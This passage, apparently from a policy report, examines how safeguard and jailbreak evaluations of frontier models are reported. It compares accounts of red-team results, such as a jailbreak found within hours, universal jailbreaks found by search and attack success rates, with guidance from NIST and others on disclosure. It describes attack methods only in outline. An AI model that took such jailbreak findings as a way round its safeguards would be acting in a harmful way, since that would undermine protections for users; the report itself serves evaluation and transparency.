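| AISI: jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in hours, extended in days | Absent | Partly stated (hours and days) | Partly stated (single-turn, then multi-turn) | Absent | Absent | Anthropic's model card, through CNAS |
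| CAISI: Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Anthropic |
| FAR.AI: universal jailbreaks of four models | Absent | Partly stated (attacks per model, and cost) | Absent | Stated (random and expert-guided search) | Partly stated (success on over three quarters of requests) | FAR.AI |
| Gray Swan's benchmark: 2.0% success against Claude Opus 5 | Absent | Stated (15 attempts) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Anthropic's system card |

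The account of FAR.AI's test covers the most conditions and is the only one in the table that comes directly from the evaluator. Five results are far too few to prove that the two are connected, but a developer summarising somebody else's test has an incentive to keep the verdict and drop the details. Anthropic's account of CAISI's judgement of Fable 5 is the clearest case, because it reports what sounds like strong support from a government body but gives no number, budget or grader that a reader could check.

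Readers cannot tell from any of the five accounts whether the evaluator withheld a missing detail for safety or somebody left it out to save space. MLCommons does better by stating what it withholds and why. An institute could do the same in a line or two, such as "We have withheld the prompts because the developer has not yet fixed the weakness."

Reports should also disclose who paid for a test and who could stop its publication. AISI and CAISI are government bodies, but in three of the five accounts above, the developer of the tested model published the findings. FAR.AI published its own leaderboard, though it also does testing for developers. A contract that lets a developer veto publication would make the published results look better than the full set, even if every result were accurate. The evaluator could publish the relevant contract terms, or at least say whether the developer had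 a veto.

Developers have started to describe what they expect from external tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessments as a way to validate the company's claims, guard against blind spots and increase transparency. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which OpenAI published in May 2026, covers tests of safeguards as well as capabilities.

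OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* summarises what the company wants assessments to disclose: which system the evaluators tested, what tools the model could use, what software ran the test, how they drew out the model's capabilities, what resources they had and how they checked the results. These details would make every row of the table more informative, as well as OpenAI's own 91.5% refusal figure for GPT-6 Astra.

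OpenAI says that its work with CAISI and AISI on capability tests and on safeguards against biological misuse led to concrete improvements in its systems. This benefit doesn't depend on publication, but customers still need the test conditions to know how hard the improved safeguards are to break.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to state the context of use they have in mind, including whether the test represents a typical, skilled or malicious user. This item isn't on OpenAI's list. It takes only one sentence to report, and a 2% attack success rate is a very different result with skilled attackers than with typical users.

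### NIST and the international network

Official guidance could give all these evaluators a common reporting template. The most relevant text is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), a set of voluntary guidelines. Practice 4.2 of its second public draft (January 2025) covers red-teaming safeguards.

That practice covers three of the five conditions reasonably well. Here it is beside OpenAI's list:

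| Condition | NIST, practice 4.2 | OpenAI's list |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Anything the red team didn't know about the design of the safeguards | Nothing explicit |
| Query budget | Time and resources, but no number of queries | Resources available |
| Turns | Nothing | Nothing explicit |
| Human or automated attackers | Who was on the red team and their expertise | Methods used to draw out capabilities |
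| Grading | A measure of success and how far the red team succeeded, but no grading procedure | Checks on the results |

The first row is the most valuable. NIST wants the red team to have at least as much information as a real attacker would, and wants developers to state any remaining gaps. If Anthropic had done this in its June statement about Fable 5, readers would have known whether the thousands of hours came from people who understood the classifiers.

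NIST also recommends comparing the red team's skill, time and resources with those of the attacker it simulates. If the red team has less, the developer can compensate by giving it better access or an easier task. For example, a company that can't hire specialists for a year might let its red team attack one filter at a time. The company would then need to disclose this in its report, because the result would overstate how easily an outsider could get through the whole system.

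The practice omits queries and turns, perhaps because the draft was written with human red teams in mind. These teams usually measure their work in hours, which doesn't show how many requests they sent.

NIST's draft asks for much less detail about safeguard tests than about capability tests. For a capability test, it asks for enough detail for someone to reproduce it, including the prompts, the model's settings and any model used for grading. For red-teaming, it asks for a description of the exercise and a high-level summary of the results. Safety concerns may justify withholding the prompts, but not details about the grader.

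A company could follow NIST's practice 4.2 completely without publishing any of the full documentation. NIST describes this documentation as material for internal records or for sharing outside the company, and accepts that a developer may show sensitive parts only to national security authorities.

NIST announced a draft on benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. In July, an international guide that builds on the draft still linked to its initial version, which suggests that NIST had not yet finished it.

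NIST AI 800-3, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), recommends explicit statistical models for benchmark results, which can estimate each question's difficulty and the uncertainty in the overall score. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk* uses a similar idea to predict how the attack success rate in jailbreak tests rises with more attempts.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government institutes and offices. It used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its ten members include the UK, the US, Canada, Singapore and the European Union. The network's *Best Practice* (2026) advises third-party evaluators on automated tests of language models. It excludes safeguard testing and red-teaming, including automated refusal tests, although two of the network's institutes test safeguards for the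 leading developers. The members say that they may cover such areas in future.

Parts of the guide would apply easily to safeguard evaluations. It recommends that evaluators compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample, and record every change they make to a test along with its effect. For an adaptive attack, such a record would show what the attackers tried, what failed and what they changed in response to the defence.

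The guide also recommends always scoring outputs in the same way, while recognising that different models may need different prompts to perform at their best. This distinction could help with the disagreement between security researchers and measurement specialists. For safeguards, it would mean using one grading standard for every defence while letting attackers tailor their attack to each. That would give Nasr and colleagues the strong attacks they want while meeting Chouldechova and colleagues' demand for a consistent definition of success. Evaluators would still have to state how much effort went into each attack, since otherwise the defence whose attackers gave up soonest would look best.
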